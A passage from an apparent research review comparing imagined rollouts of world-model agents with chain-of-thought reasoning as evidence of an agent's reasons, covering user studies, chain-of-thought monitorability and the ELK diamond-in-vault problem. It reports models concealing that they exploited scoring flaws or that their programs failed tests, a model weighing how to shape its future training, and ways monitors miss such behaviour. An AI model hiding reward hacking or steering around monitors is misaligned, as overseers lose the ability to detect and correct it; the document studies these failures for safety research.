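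| Explanation | Share correct (115 people) |
|---|---|
| Summary of the agent's behaviour | 0.31 |
| Two futures | 0.42 |
| Bar chart of expected rewards | 0.45 |
| Two futures and bar chart | 0.64 |

The combination did significantly better than any of the other three. In a second study, 49 people tried all the explanations except the summary, and the combination again did best, scoring 0.63. Yet 26 people ranked it last and 28 ranked the two futures first, so asking people what they prefer would have been a poor way to choose a display. Confidence and satisfaction hardly differed between explanations in either study.

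These results suggest that showing predicted rewards beside decoded rollouts could help people understand an agent, and Dreamer already predicts a reward at every step. But Amitai and colleagues split the expected reward into parts, such as speed and lane changes, while a standard Dreamer agent predicts only the total.

Their method also depends on choosing the right moments. In an ordinary stretch of driving, the car can undo a single different action almost at once, so the two futures look alike. When Amitai and colleagues picked moments by how often they occurred, people learned little from the less informative ones unless they also had the bar chart.

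### Stopping a robot before it moves

Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2017) ran the closest test of whether people know when not to trust a robot, in *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays*. They asked 32 people to judge whether 14 movements of a robot arm would hit blocks on a table. Each person did this in three ways: watching the moving arm with a stop button in hand, viewing the planned movement on a monitor, and viewing it through a headset that drew the arm's future positions over the real scene.

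Accuracy alone can mislead here, because someone who stops every movement catches every collision. Rosen and colleagues therefore also computed

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate}) ,$$

where a hit is a collision that the person catches, a false alarm is a safe movement that the person rejects, and $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. Stopping everything, or stopping at random, gives a $d'$ of zero.

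| What people saw | Accuracy | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|
| The moving arm | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| The plan on a monitor | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| The plan in a headset | 0.76 | 1.79 |

The monitor was not significantly better than watching the arm. Seeing a plan in advance therefore helped much more when people could see it in three dimensions from any side, which a decoded camera image doesn't allow. People always watched the moving arm first, so lack of practice may explain part of its low score. The other two displays alternated in order, so the comparison between them is fairer.

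The display in this study always showed the exact movement the arm would make, so people had to judge whether the plan was safe but not whether the display was accurate.

A newer system, described in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), uses similar previews to collect training data. It draws the robot's next 1.5 seconds of gripper movement in a headset, and the operator takes over if the movement looks wrong. The researchers measured how well the robot performed after learning from these corrections. When the robot only copied the corrections, previews gave no consistent advantage over corrections made without a headset. Success rose from 20% to 36% on putting a lemon in a drawer but fell from 48% to 40% on folding a towel. When training also used the movements that operators had rejected, previews led to higher success on all four tasks.

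This shows that operators' corrections can be useful, but it doesn't measure how often they recognised a bad movement. The preview contains only the gripper's path, so the operator has to imagine what will happen to the lemon. A decoded rollout would also show the lemon, though its prediction might be wrong.

### Trust that rises without a reason

Studies of automated vehicles have mostly relied on passengers' ratings. In *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023) first compared displays in a simulated city with 280 people and found no significant differences in trust. They then showed 238 people a recording of a real drive, with or without the car's planned path and its predictions for other vehicles. The planned path raised trust from 3.41 to 3.71 out of 5. People also said it was clearer what the car would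 do next (5.10 compared with 4.90 out of 7), but the researchers did not ask them to predict it.

The displays also improved people's opinion of the driving, although the driving was the same and a human was at the wheel throughout. Ratings of the car's braking and acceleration rose from 4.88 with no display to 5.83 with both displays, and ratings of its steering rose from 5.14 to 5.98. Colley and colleagues acknowledge that testing whether trust is appropriate would require vehicles of different ability. If it is appropriate, trust should rise for the good vehicles and fall for the bad ones.

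Trust can also grow when the predictions are unreliable. In *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025) showed 50 people videos of driving twice a day for three days. Labels in the videos showed what the vehicle detected and whether it expected pedestrians to cross. Trust increased over the three days even though the labels were inconsistent, though some of that increase may reflect growing familiarity. Jansen and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which explanations helped people predict a vehicle's actions without directly increasing their trust.

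### What people have not yet been tested on

| Study | What people saw | Next action | Cause of failure | When not to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Decoded past states | no | yes | trust ratings only |
| Huber and colleagues | Altered frames | no | no | choice between agents |
| *RACCER* | Altered states | yes | no | no |
| Amitai and colleagues | Correct futures from a simulator | no | no | no |
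| Rosen and colleagues | The arm's exact plan | no | no | yes, for collisions |
| Colley and colleagues | The car's planned path | ratings only | no | trust ratings only |

None of these studies tested any of the three abilities on decoded rollouts from a learned world model. Related work is also scarce. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists only six works that compare an agent's sequence of actions with an alternative sequence. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have applied counterfactual explanations of reinforcement learning agents only in simple settings such as gridworlds and Atari games. *Foresee* (2026) tested AI-generated video previews with 24 people, but the previews showed steps in the person's own task, such as mixing a cocktail.

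Results from accurate displays may not apply to rollouts, because a rollout can wrongly show the agent succeeding. In *DreamTrue* (2026), people labelled generated videos of simulated two-armed robots as successes or failures, and the researchers compared the labels with what happened in the simulator. The baseline world models often showed a completed task when the grasp had failed in the simulator. According to the line fitted to their results, a policy that succeeds 10% of the time in the simulator would appear to succeed about 18% of the time in the videos. A new training method cut the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

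A rollout can also show a failure but misrepresent its cause. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested seven world models and found that a model can predict the right outcomes without reproducing how the policy fails. In one example, the generated robot tries to grasp the basket, which is the wrong target, so someone diagnosing the failure from the rollout would try to fix a planning mistake that the real policy did not make.

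### An experiment with misleading rollouts

The missing experiment could use a DreamerV3 agent in a simulated kitchen whose layout changes from one training episode to the next, so that no single "before" picture gives away the answer. Dreamer doesn't consult its rollouts when it acts, but they may still help people forecast what it will do. The experimenters would run every test episode to the end in the simulator and choose 40 of them:

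| | Rollout shows success | Rollout shows failure |
|---|---|---|
| Agent succeeds | 16 episodes | 4 episodes |
| Agent fails | 4 episodes | 16 episodes |

All participants would see the current frame. The first group would see only that, the second would also see the decoded rollout, and the third would also see the real future from the simulator, which shows how well people do with a perfect prediction. The fourth would also see a rollout with randomly chosen actions. If trust rose as much in the fourth group as in the second, people would be trusting the agent more because they saw a video, regardless of what it showed.

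In each episode, participants would decide whether to stop the agent, then rate their confidence. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026), people similarly give a prediction, a confidence rating and a trust rating after every video of a moving robot. The payment should reward correct decisions and penalise needless stops, since otherwise the safest strategy is to stop the agent every time.

The eight misleading episodes are essential for identifying people who always believe the rollout. Such a person would have a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2, which gives a $d'$ of 1.68. This is nearly as high as the average with Rosen and colleagues' headset, even though the person would be wrong in all eight misleading episodes. The experimenters should therefore score accurate and misleading episodes separately.

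Two further tasks would test the other abilities. After some of the failures, participants would describe the cause in their own words, and graders who didn't know each participant's group would compare the answers with the known cause. Some of these failures should involve an object irrelevant to the task, as in Singh and colleagues' hardest scenario. Participants would then predict the agent's next action in ten new episodes with no display, as in *RACCER*.

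About 36 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point difference between two groups, if accuracy varied between people about as much as in Rosen and colleagues' study (a standard deviation of 0.15). Comparing the groups on the misleading episodes would take more people because those scores would be noisier, but this comparison is the most important one for safety. If the rollout group did better than the current-frame group overall but stopped fewer of the four failures that looked like successes, the display would be making the agent's least visible failures harder to catch.

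## Does an imagined future reveal an agent's reasons as a chain of thought does?

A rollout can show a viewer what an agent will do next without showing why. Suppose a household robot has to carry a glass of wine from the kitchen to the dining table. The direct route crosses a rug, and the robot's decoded rollout shows it going around the rug and setting down a full glass. The robot may be protecting the wine or merely keeping its wheels off the rug, and the video would look the same in both cases.

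To explain the choice, an inspector needs a contrast: the alternatives, the outcome the robot predicted for each one, and the score it gave each outcome. Suppose the robot is a decision-time planner that compares two routes:

| Route | Time | Predicted chance of a spill | Crosses the rug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 seconds | 20% | yes |
| Detour | 18 seconds | 0% | no |

One version of the robot loses 1 point per second and 100 points for a spill. Its expected scores are

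$$-10 - 0.2 \times 100 = -30 \ \text{ for the direct route,} \qquad -18 \ \text{ for the detour.}$$

The robot takes a route that is 8 seconds longer to avoid an expected loss of 20 points. If the penalty for a spill were less than 40 points, it would take the direct route.

Another version has no penalty for spills but loses 20 points whenever it drives onto the rug. Its scores are also −30 and −18. The two robots imagine the same futures, give them the same scores and take the same detour. They would behave differently on a slippery tiled floor with the same 20% risk of spilling the wine, where the robot that only avoids rugs would take the direct route.

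The explanation for the robot's detour also depends on the alternative, so a question about why it took the detour is incomplete unless it names one. The detour protects the wine or the wheels when compared with the direct route, and gets the wine to the table when compared with staying in the kitchen.

Reinforcement learning has a standard measure of such contrasts, which Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, apply to written reasoning. The advantage of an action $a$ in a state $s$ is

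$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

where $Q$ is the expected score after taking that action and $V$ is the expected score averaged over what the agent normally does. If an agent with these scores took the detour three times out of four, $V$ would be $0.75 \times (-18) + 0.25 \times (-30) = -21$. The detour would have an advantage of 3 and the direct route one of −9. These numbers measure how much the choice mattered, but they are the same whether the robot is avoiding spills or the rug.

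### Four kinds of evidence about the detour

A rollout of the detour shows that the robot's world model predicts arrival with a full glass. Rollouts of the direct route show a spill about one time in five. The inspector needs several rollouts of the direct route, because a single one would show no spill about 80% of the time and make the detour look pointless.

The value estimates show which route the robot prefers and by how much, here 12 points. They would also show why if the designers had built the score from named parts, like those in the bar charts that helped people understand a simulated car. A single total doesn't separate the penalty for a spill from the penalty for driving on the rug.

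An intervention can show whether the robot is avoiding spills or avoiding the rug. The inspector changes the predicted states of the direct route so that the glass stays upright, without changing the robot's information about the present. If the robot is avoiding spills, the direct route's score rises to −10 and the robot goes straight across. If it is avoiding the rug, the score stays at −30 and its choice of route doesn't change. The inspector first has to find an edit that alters only the glass, which is often difficult.

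Suppose the robot also contains a language model that writes before each choice. It might write, "The rug could make me spill the wine, so I'll go around." That sentence names the alternative, the predicted outcome and the goal. But the robot that avoids rugs could write it too, because a language model learns from what people write, and people usually give that reason for walking carefully with a full glass.

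| Evidence | Robot that avoids spills | Robot that avoids the rug |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout of the detour | full glass arrives | full glass arrives |
| Rollouts of the direct route | one spill in five | one spill in five |
| Scores | −30 and −18 | −30 and −18 |
| Edit that removes the spill | takes the direct route | keeps to the detour |
| Written explanation | probably mentions the wine | may mention the wine or the rug |

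A trained Dreamer agent does not compare routes when it acts. An inspector can generate and score both routes, but that would only reconstruct the agent's reason afterwards.

### Why hard tasks should force reasoning into the text

A chain of thought is the text a language model writes while working towards an answer. It is legible if a person can understand it without special tools, and faithful if it matches the process that produced the model's behaviour. It is monitorable if it contains enough information for an observer to predict or detect the behaviour of interest.

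In the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that models that "think" in human language give overseers a rare chance to spot an intention to misbehave. They expect monitoring to miss some misbehaviour and warn that the opportunity may be fragile. They recommend using such monitoring alongside other safety methods.

The main reason for optimism is that a language model can do only so much computation without writing anything down. A standard model produces each word in one pass through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many calculations it can do in sequence. For a longer calculation, it writes an intermediate result and reads it back in later passes. If a harmful plan is too complicated for a single pass, part of it should therefore appear in the text.

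Some results support this argument. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments by Emmons and colleagues in which monitoring worked perfectly or nearly so on tasks that the models could not do without written reasoning. In the failures known at the time, the model may already have had its answer and written the reasoning afterwards to justify it.

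OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. The underlying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), scores a monitor by multiplying the share of bad cases it catches by the share of harmless cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% of bad cases and clears 80% of harmless ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that decides by coin toss scores 0.25.

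*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI has said its monitoring system would probably have caught its agents' unsanctioned activity in the Hugging Face incident if it had been running. This evidence is a developer's judgement after the event, but it concerns a real failure rather than a benchmark.

### Influences that necessary reasoning leaves out

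Bürger and colleagues tested whether monitoring still works when the model needs its chain of thought. They gave models difficult questions with and without a particular detail, such as a patient's sex, and measured how often the models gave a certain answer. If the rate is $p_1$ with the detail and $p_0$ without it, then at least

$$R = \frac{\max(0,\ p_1 - p_0)}{p_1}$$

of the answers with the detail depended on it (assuming that, when the detail is present, the model gives the answer without its influence at a rate of at most $p_0$). Suppose a model gives a diagnosis 60% of the time with the detail and 40% without it. Then $R$ is one third. If only 5% of the chains of thought behind that diagnosis mention the detail's influence, the monitorability score is $0.05/0.33 = 0.15$, where 1 is a pass.

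To exclude justifications written after the fact, the study included only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the answer without a chain of thought. On a hard medical task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the remaining correct answers, and another clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The models almost never mentioned either influence.

Bürger and colleagues explain how this can happen. To reach an answer, a model may need written reasoning to convert laboratory values into familiar units, but it may then take the patient's age into account in a single pass, without needing to write about it. They expect monitoring to become reliable when the behaviour of interest itself needs many consecutive passes, though they have not tested this.

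The medical task was harmless, and a patient's sex can be a good reason for a diagnosis, but the models failed to report what they had used. This matters for the wine robot because a preference for staying off the rug is also simple enough to influence a decision in a single pass. The robot could write out a long, accurate calculation of both routes without mentioning the preference that decided between them. The argument from hard tasks therefore gives more reason to expect a chain of thought to reveal complicated plans than simple preferences.

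The range of tasks that need written reasoning is also shrinking. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models reason better without a chain of thought when their base model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text more accurately. Lowering perplexity is a central aim of training, so ordinary progress may reduce monitorability. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of this relationship and asks all the leading developers to publish their own evidence.

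Some changes in architecture have a similar effect. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (November 2026) presented a model that runs its middle layers three times for every token, so that it can reason more per token and write less. This loosens the limit on silent calculation that the argument depends on.

### Which steps matter

Even a complete chain of thought can be hard to interpret if a reader can't tell which steps affected the answer. Du and colleagues measured each step's effect by resampling. They stopped a model after each step of its reasoning, let it finish 50 times from that point, and counted how often it reached its original answer. They called a step consequential if it changed that probability by more than 10 percentage points, with at least 95% confidence.

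In one geometry problem, the model twice remarked, in similar words, that it might have made a mistake. The first remark didn't change the probability. The second led it to find a sign error in the position of a point and raised the probability from about 52% to about 94%. A reader couldn't have told from the wording which remark would change the probability.

In the main test, which used the small model Qwen3-1.7B with its extended "thinking" mode off, only 1.8% of steps were consequential. Du and colleagues then asked other language models to identify these steps from the text. Ranking every consequential step above every other step would score 1, and a random ranking would score about 0.02. Because the labels were estimates, even an ideal judge would have scored only about 0.5 to 0.6.

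| Judge | Answers that were wrong | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for the task | 0.28 to 0.30 | 0.065 to 0.10 |
| Cautious estimate of the highest possible score | about 0.6 | 0.51 to 0.64 |

Judges without this training did much worse, and the best of them scored about a ninth of the ceiling. The trained judges may have done better on wrong answers partly because the consequential step was often the one that announced the answer, which is easy to spot. Right answers are a more interesting test because their consequential steps include those where the model works out how to solve the problem.

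A step with no measured importance can still be necessary. Suppose a model always evaluates a long logical expression correctly. Resampling from any point gives the correct answer, so every step has an advantage of zero, even though the model needs to evaluate each part. As with the detour, the result depends on what the step is compared with. Advantage compares it with what the model would probably have written instead, which may be the same calculation in different words.

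For the same reason, one of Du and colleagues' conclusions is a little too strong. In thinking mode, the share of responses that were likely to be right from the first step rose from 24% to 61%, and they describe the problems in this group as effectively solved before the response begins. But each resampled response still contained a chain of thought, so the model may solve these problems reliably because it reasons about them, whichever words it uses.

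Their experiment with hints is harder to explain this way. They asked a model to judge who was at fault in everyday disputes, sometimes with a cue suggesting the answer. The share of responses containing at least one consequential step fell from 58% without the cue to 15% with it. The model also agreed with the cue 95% of the time, so the cue had mostly determined the verdict before the model began reasoning.

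*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that a probe can read a reasoning step's importance from the model's activations, even before the model writes the next steps, while the text alone doesn't reveal it accurately. Finding a language model's reasons may therefore require the same tools as interpreting Dreamer's latent states, even though its chain of thought is readable.

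Other tests change the chain of thought directly. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) makes small random changes to the numbers in a step and calls the step "decorative" if the answer hardly depends on it. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, propose three tests, each aimed at a different fault:

- Removing the chain of thought tests whether the model wrote it to justify an answer it already had. If so, the answer should stay about as likely.
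- Paraphrasing it tests whether the model relies on a hidden code in the wording. If so, the answer should become less likely.
- Replacing it with reasoning about an unrelated problem tests whether the model does its real work silently. If so, the answer should again stay about as likely.

These are close relatives of the tests for post-hoc decoders and verbalisers.

### Faithful reasoning and successful monitoring

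Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, present an example of a faithful chain of thought that is hard to monitor and an example of an unfaithful one that can be monitored successfully.

In their first study, language models looked for security flaws in computer code. Probes could detect from a model's activations whether its reasoning identified a flaw. Removing the probe's direction from the activations changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions, which is some evidence that the verdict depended on what the reasoning described. But a jury of three other language models could not reliably judge whether the analysis was correct, even when given the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. The jury gave the exact label 42% of the time, whereas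 always choosing the most common label would have been correct 53% of the time.

A human expert who saw the same material agreed moderately well with the original human labels, so the jury probably had enough information but judged it poorly. One monitor may therefore be able to use a chain of thought that another can't.

In the second study, models answered factual questions that sometimes included a hint from an authority. A monitor identified the answers that the hint had changed, but a simple rule that looked only at the final answer did just as well, so the monitor's success is no evidence that the chain of thought helped. Seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism for the change, so it remained unknown whether the written reasoning was faithful.

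The same distinction applies to imagined futures. *GreenWAM*'s predicted videos were good for monitoring in familiar scenes even though they were not the robot's reason for acting, and the same can be true of a trained Dreamer agent's rollouts. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, its outputs and any other available evidence, which is broad enough to cover both cases.

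### Reasoning with images

Some vision-language models produce chains of thought that mix text with pictures. When asked about a small detail in an image, such a model writes some reasoning, zooms in on part of the image, writes more, and then answers. These chains of thought fall between purely written ones and imagined futures. The pictures appear to show what the model based its answer on.

To test this, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, altered the pictures and the text in the chain separately in two models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner. In one experiment they replaced each zoomed-in picture with a different part of the image and kept the text. In the other they inserted mistakes into the text and kept the pictures. Replacing the pictures hardly changed accuracy, and sometimes raised it slightly, while mistakes in the text lowered it much more.

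Liu and colleagues blame the training, which rewarded the models for including zoomed-in pictures whether or not they were the right ones. They propose an extra reward for pictures that contain enough information to answer the question and as little else as possible. In their tests, this reward made the pictures considerably more faithful.

The swap may underestimate the pictures' influence. If a model zooms in on a sign and writes "the sign is red", replacing the picture afterwards leaves that sentence in place, and the model can still answer from it. The picture would have mattered at the time, but the experiment would not detect this. A stricter test would swap the picture and let the model write the rest of its reasoning again.

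*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) removes a single object from an image and measures how much the answer probabilities shift. A faithful explanation should mention the object when the shift is large. Across eight models, the chains of thought sometimes left out an object whose removal had a large effect and mentioned one whose removal had little.

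Explanations that the models wrote after answering matched the shifts better than chains of thought written beforehand, even though the later explanations couldn't have influenced the answers. An account can therefore be a fairly good guide to what affected a decision without having played any part in it, much like a Dreamer rollout.

The pictures in these studies show parts of a real image rather than a predicted future, so the results don't carry over directly to world action models. In Tang and colleagues' policies, reversing the order of the imagined future did disrupt the robot's actions, especially in unfamiliar scenes. A picture's influence on a decision seems to depend on how it was used in training, so an inspector has to test each system.

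### What training does to the text

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) describe a chain of thought as a learned representation, like a latent state, that happens to consist of words. Training shapes it to produce answers that earn rewards. It will help a monitor only if training also preserves the information the monitor needs.

Developers can make a chain of thought less useful as evidence of an agent's reasons by training on the text itself. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google DeepMind's safety card for its model Gemini 4 Argon. In a small experimental run, the reward could depend on the model's visible thoughts. When the model exploited flaws in the scoring, it did not say so in 11.2% of cases at the start of the run and 36.4% by the end. In a similar run where the thoughts were hidden from the reward, the model kept mentioning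 such behaviour about as often as before, so the pressure on the text is the likely cause of the increase.

A related concern is controllability, a model's ability to change its chain of thought on request. A model that can do this easily may also be able to keep incriminating thoughts out of it. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that leading models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning, and that controllability fell with longer reasoning and with more training after the initial stage. In November, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability. Whether training raises or lowers it may depend on the details, so the March result is weak evidence that future models will remain easy to monitor.

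Developers already report that their newest models are harder to monitor. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra substantially harder to monitor than that of its earlier models. Google DeepMind calls Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors, though still legible and informative, and Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Davies and Bearman note that most of these findings come from the developers' own private tests, which outsiders can't easily repeat or compare. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, has reached a similar conclusion from its own results. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected.

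Training can also restore some of the monitorability it has removed. Anwar and colleagues reward a chain of thought if the model's output is much more likely after that chain than after other chains for the same prompt. This trains the model to include information about what it will do, without revealing what a monitor is looking for. They tested the method on a model that had learned to write shorter reasoning, which had lowered its monitorability on hard science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Their training recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length.

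Another model had learned to hide that its programs failed some tests. Before the new training, a monitor caught 1.4% of these cases. Afterwards it still missed most of them but caught 37.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%.

### Comparing the two

An imagined future by itself shows only what an agent predicts will happen, whereas a chain of thought can state a reason for the agent's action, although that may not be the actual reason.

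| | Imagined future | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Causal role | Clear for planners that compare rollouts, absent for a trained Dreamer agent at the moment of acting, and a matter for testing in world action models | Varies from step to step, and the text doesn't reveal it reliably |
| Completeness | Leaves out what the world model doesn't represent and what the decoder doesn't draw | Leaves out influences that the model can handle silently |
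| Ease of reading | Needs a decoder, a probe or a verbaliser | Easy to read, but hard to rank by importance |
| Ability to state goals | None without the scores, and limited even with them | Can name goals, motives and doubts |
| Checking against later events | Direct for the action the agent takes | Possible for predictions, but not for motives |
| Fragility under training | Less studied, with prediction error as a partial safeguard | Researchers have observed damage from several kinds of training |

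An imagined future has the advantage that it can be checked against later events. If a robot carrying a glass of wine imagines arriving with the glass full, a camera can confirm it seconds later. If the robot also imagines a spill on the direct route and takes another one, the spill is harder to check because the robot never goes that way. No later image can confirm a written motive such as "I want to protect the wine". To test the motive, an inspector has to change the circumstances and see whether the robot's behaviour changes as you would expect if the motive were real.

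The difference in fragility comes from what each representation learns to match. Dreamer's training compares its predictions with encodings of what the camera recorded, so it penalises false predictions. A chain of thought usually has no such external standard, so a misleading one goes unpenalised if it leads to a rewarded answer. Models such as MuZero also lack this safeguard because they learn to predict only rewards, values and moves. Even for Dreamer, the safeguard might weaken if developers penalised agents for imagining accidents, because a world model could reduce that penalty by predicting fewer accidents instead of helping the agent avoid them.

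Imagined futures reveal an agent's reasons best in a planner like the wine robot, whose rollouts and scores are the calculation that selects its action. An inspector can list the alternatives the planner compared, see what it predicted for each, and edit one prediction to find out whether the choice changes. A chain of thought rarely offers such direct evidence of what caused a decision. The planner's training also never rewards it for giving an acceptable explanation, so its rollouts aren't shaped to satisfy a reader.

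The strongest argument for a chain of thought is that it can reveal a motive nobody thought to look for. During reinforcement learning, an internal model at OpenAI sometimes considered how its actions might shape the behaviour of future models, and in some cases it avoided behaviour that training could have reinforced. A video of a predicted scene could not show that consideration, and nobody would have trained a probe for it without already suspecting it. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, describe chain-of-thought monitoring as an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy because it lets people oversee the reasoning itself. A written motive may be incomplete or false, but it gives the inspector a specific claim to test.

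If a robot produced both a chain of thought and imagined rollouts, an inspector could use each to check the other. Suppose the robot writes that it is going around the rug to avoid spilling the wine. The inspector replaces the glass with a sealed bottle, which removes the risk. A robot that was only avoiding a spill should now score the direct route at −10 and take it. If the robot still goes around the rug, and its rollouts no longer show a spill on the direct route, avoiding a spill was not the whole reason for the detour.

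## Could reading the world model be enough to tell whether an agent is safe?

A robot that protects the wine and a robot that avoids the rug can have identical world models, so an inspector who read only the world model could not tell them apart. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, nevertheless argues that the ability to read and edit an AI's whole world model would be enough for robust alignment, meaning that designers could make the AI pursue what they intend. The essay assumes that the AI's plans and values would stay hidden.

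The essay doesn't propose to discover an AI's goals by reading its world model. It proposes to use the concepts found there to give an agent new goals, in one of three ways:

- Fine-tune the AI to pursue a concept in its world model, such as obedience, instead of something easy to measure that only correlates with it.
- Discard everything except the world model and train a new policy on it.
- Write a search procedure by hand and run it over the world model.

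Small versions of the last two already exist. Barker and Leonetti trained new policies inside a frozen Dreamer world model, and LeWorldModel plans with a hand-written search over learned predictions. Both are ways to build a new agent, so they are less help in judging whether an existing agent is safe.

### Separate, shared and consistent?

According to the essay, advanced AIs will probably keep their world model in a separate module, because it's impossible to know in advance which facts will matter for planning. Suppose an AI plays chess against someone while arguing with them. The person's moves may show that the argument is distracting them, and an AI with unconnected models of chess and conversation would miss that clue.

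The essay concedes that current language models don't fit this picture well. After researchers edited one to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it said the tower was in Rome but didn't mention the tower when asked about Rome. The essay suggests that either researchers have not yet found the unified model or only more capable systems will need one.

Dreamer's policy is separate from its world model. The world model includes a reward predictor, which an inspector might mistake for a statement of the agent's goals. For example, if a Dreamer agent trained in kitchens where the cup was always on the table, its policy may have learned to go to the table, while its reward predictor correctly links the reward to the cup. In a kitchen with the cup on the floor, the reward predictor would then be a poor guide to what the agent does. The Sokoban network, by contrast, has no separate world model.

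The expectation that AIs and people will share concepts rests on the natural abstraction hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, the world largely determines which ways of summarising it are efficient, so different learners should arrive at similar concepts, such as "tree". The essay acknowledges that the same things can have several good summaries. For example, it is useful to group people by country or by profession, but neither grouping can be worked out from the other. One commenter adds that an AI may have several concepts that roughly match a human one. Another expects concepts like "chair" to be easy to find but is pessimistic about "human values".

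Probes of world models have mostly looked for simple physical quantities, and even these vary in how easy they are to find. A linear probe can read the ball's position in *Pong* from IRIS, while V-JEPA 2 encodes a ball's direction across dozens of dimensions. Concepts such as "damage" or "consent" would be harder to label and even harder to find.

Finally, the essay argues that a world model should have a consistent format because many parts of an AI have to read it. If each concept's encoding stays the same, researchers could work out the encodings once and then read the whole model. Dreamer partly supports this, since its actor, critic and predictors all read the same latent state. But in Chen and Liu's disc model, an edit to a disc's velocity moved out of its original directions in the latent space after one step, so a reader would have to track it as it moved.

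The essay also expresses less confidence about imagined rollouts than about stored knowledge. It divides a world model into a store of concepts and an engine that runs simulations, and most of the essay's arguments apply only to the store. An AI's heuristics may steer its simulations in ways that are hard to follow, much as Dreamer's actor steers its rollouts.

Even if all three expectations hold, an agent's goals remain a problem. One commenter objects that "ontology is not the whole of action", since two agents with the same concepts but different purposes would behave differently. The reply is that the essay never claimed otherwise, and that an AI can know what a paperclip is without wanting to make any. This is a good defence of the plan to build a new agent, but it also means that reading an existing agent's world model isn't enough to show that the agent is safe.

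An inspector could still use the world model to catch dangerous plans, which is a narrower task than judging whether the agent is safe. If the model predicts that a plan will end in disaster, the inspector can stop the plan without knowing the agent's motive. This requires an accurate reading of the model's predictions.

### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain why such an account is hard to get. Their report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, imagines an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI is a decision-time planner:

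1. A predictor receives the camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video that will follow.
2. A model trained on human judgements scores the predicted video.
3. The AI carries out a sequence with a high score.

Some action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, and one of them might let a thief replace the diamond with a perfect fake. The predicted video would still show a diamond on its pedestal and get a high score. But if the predictor generated the video by modeling what the thief would do, its latent state represents the theft. Christiano and colleagues call the task of getting a model to report such facts eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

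The problem arises only if the model encodes the relevant information. An encoder that processes one image at a time gives a real diamond and a perfect fake the same encoding, so no reader could use it to tell them apart. Dreamer also has a memory, which could retain information from an earlier image of the thief.

Suppose the developers train a reader to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" from the latent state $z$. They can label only cases where people are sure of the answer. Two very different readers would fit those labels:

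$$
r_{\text{direct}}(z) = T(z), \qquad r_{\text{sim}}(z, a) = B(V(z), a).
$$

The direct translator, $r_{\text{direct}}$, uses a function $T$ to turn the model's own representation of the diamond into an answer. The human simulator, $r_{\text{sim}}$, uses the predicted video $V(z)$ and the actions $a$ to compute $B$, what a person who saw them would believe.

| What happens | Predicted video | Direct translator | Human simulator | Used in training |
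|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | diamond | "yes" | "yes" | yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | empty pedestal | "no" | "no" | yes |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | diamond | "no" | "yes" | no |

Both readers answer every training question correctly, so they have the same loss, and the labels don't favour the honest one, the direct translator. Labelling errors give the human simulator a lower loss. If fakes fooled the labellers in 10 of 1,000 training examples, the direct translator's answers would differ from 10 labels, while the human simulator's would match them all.

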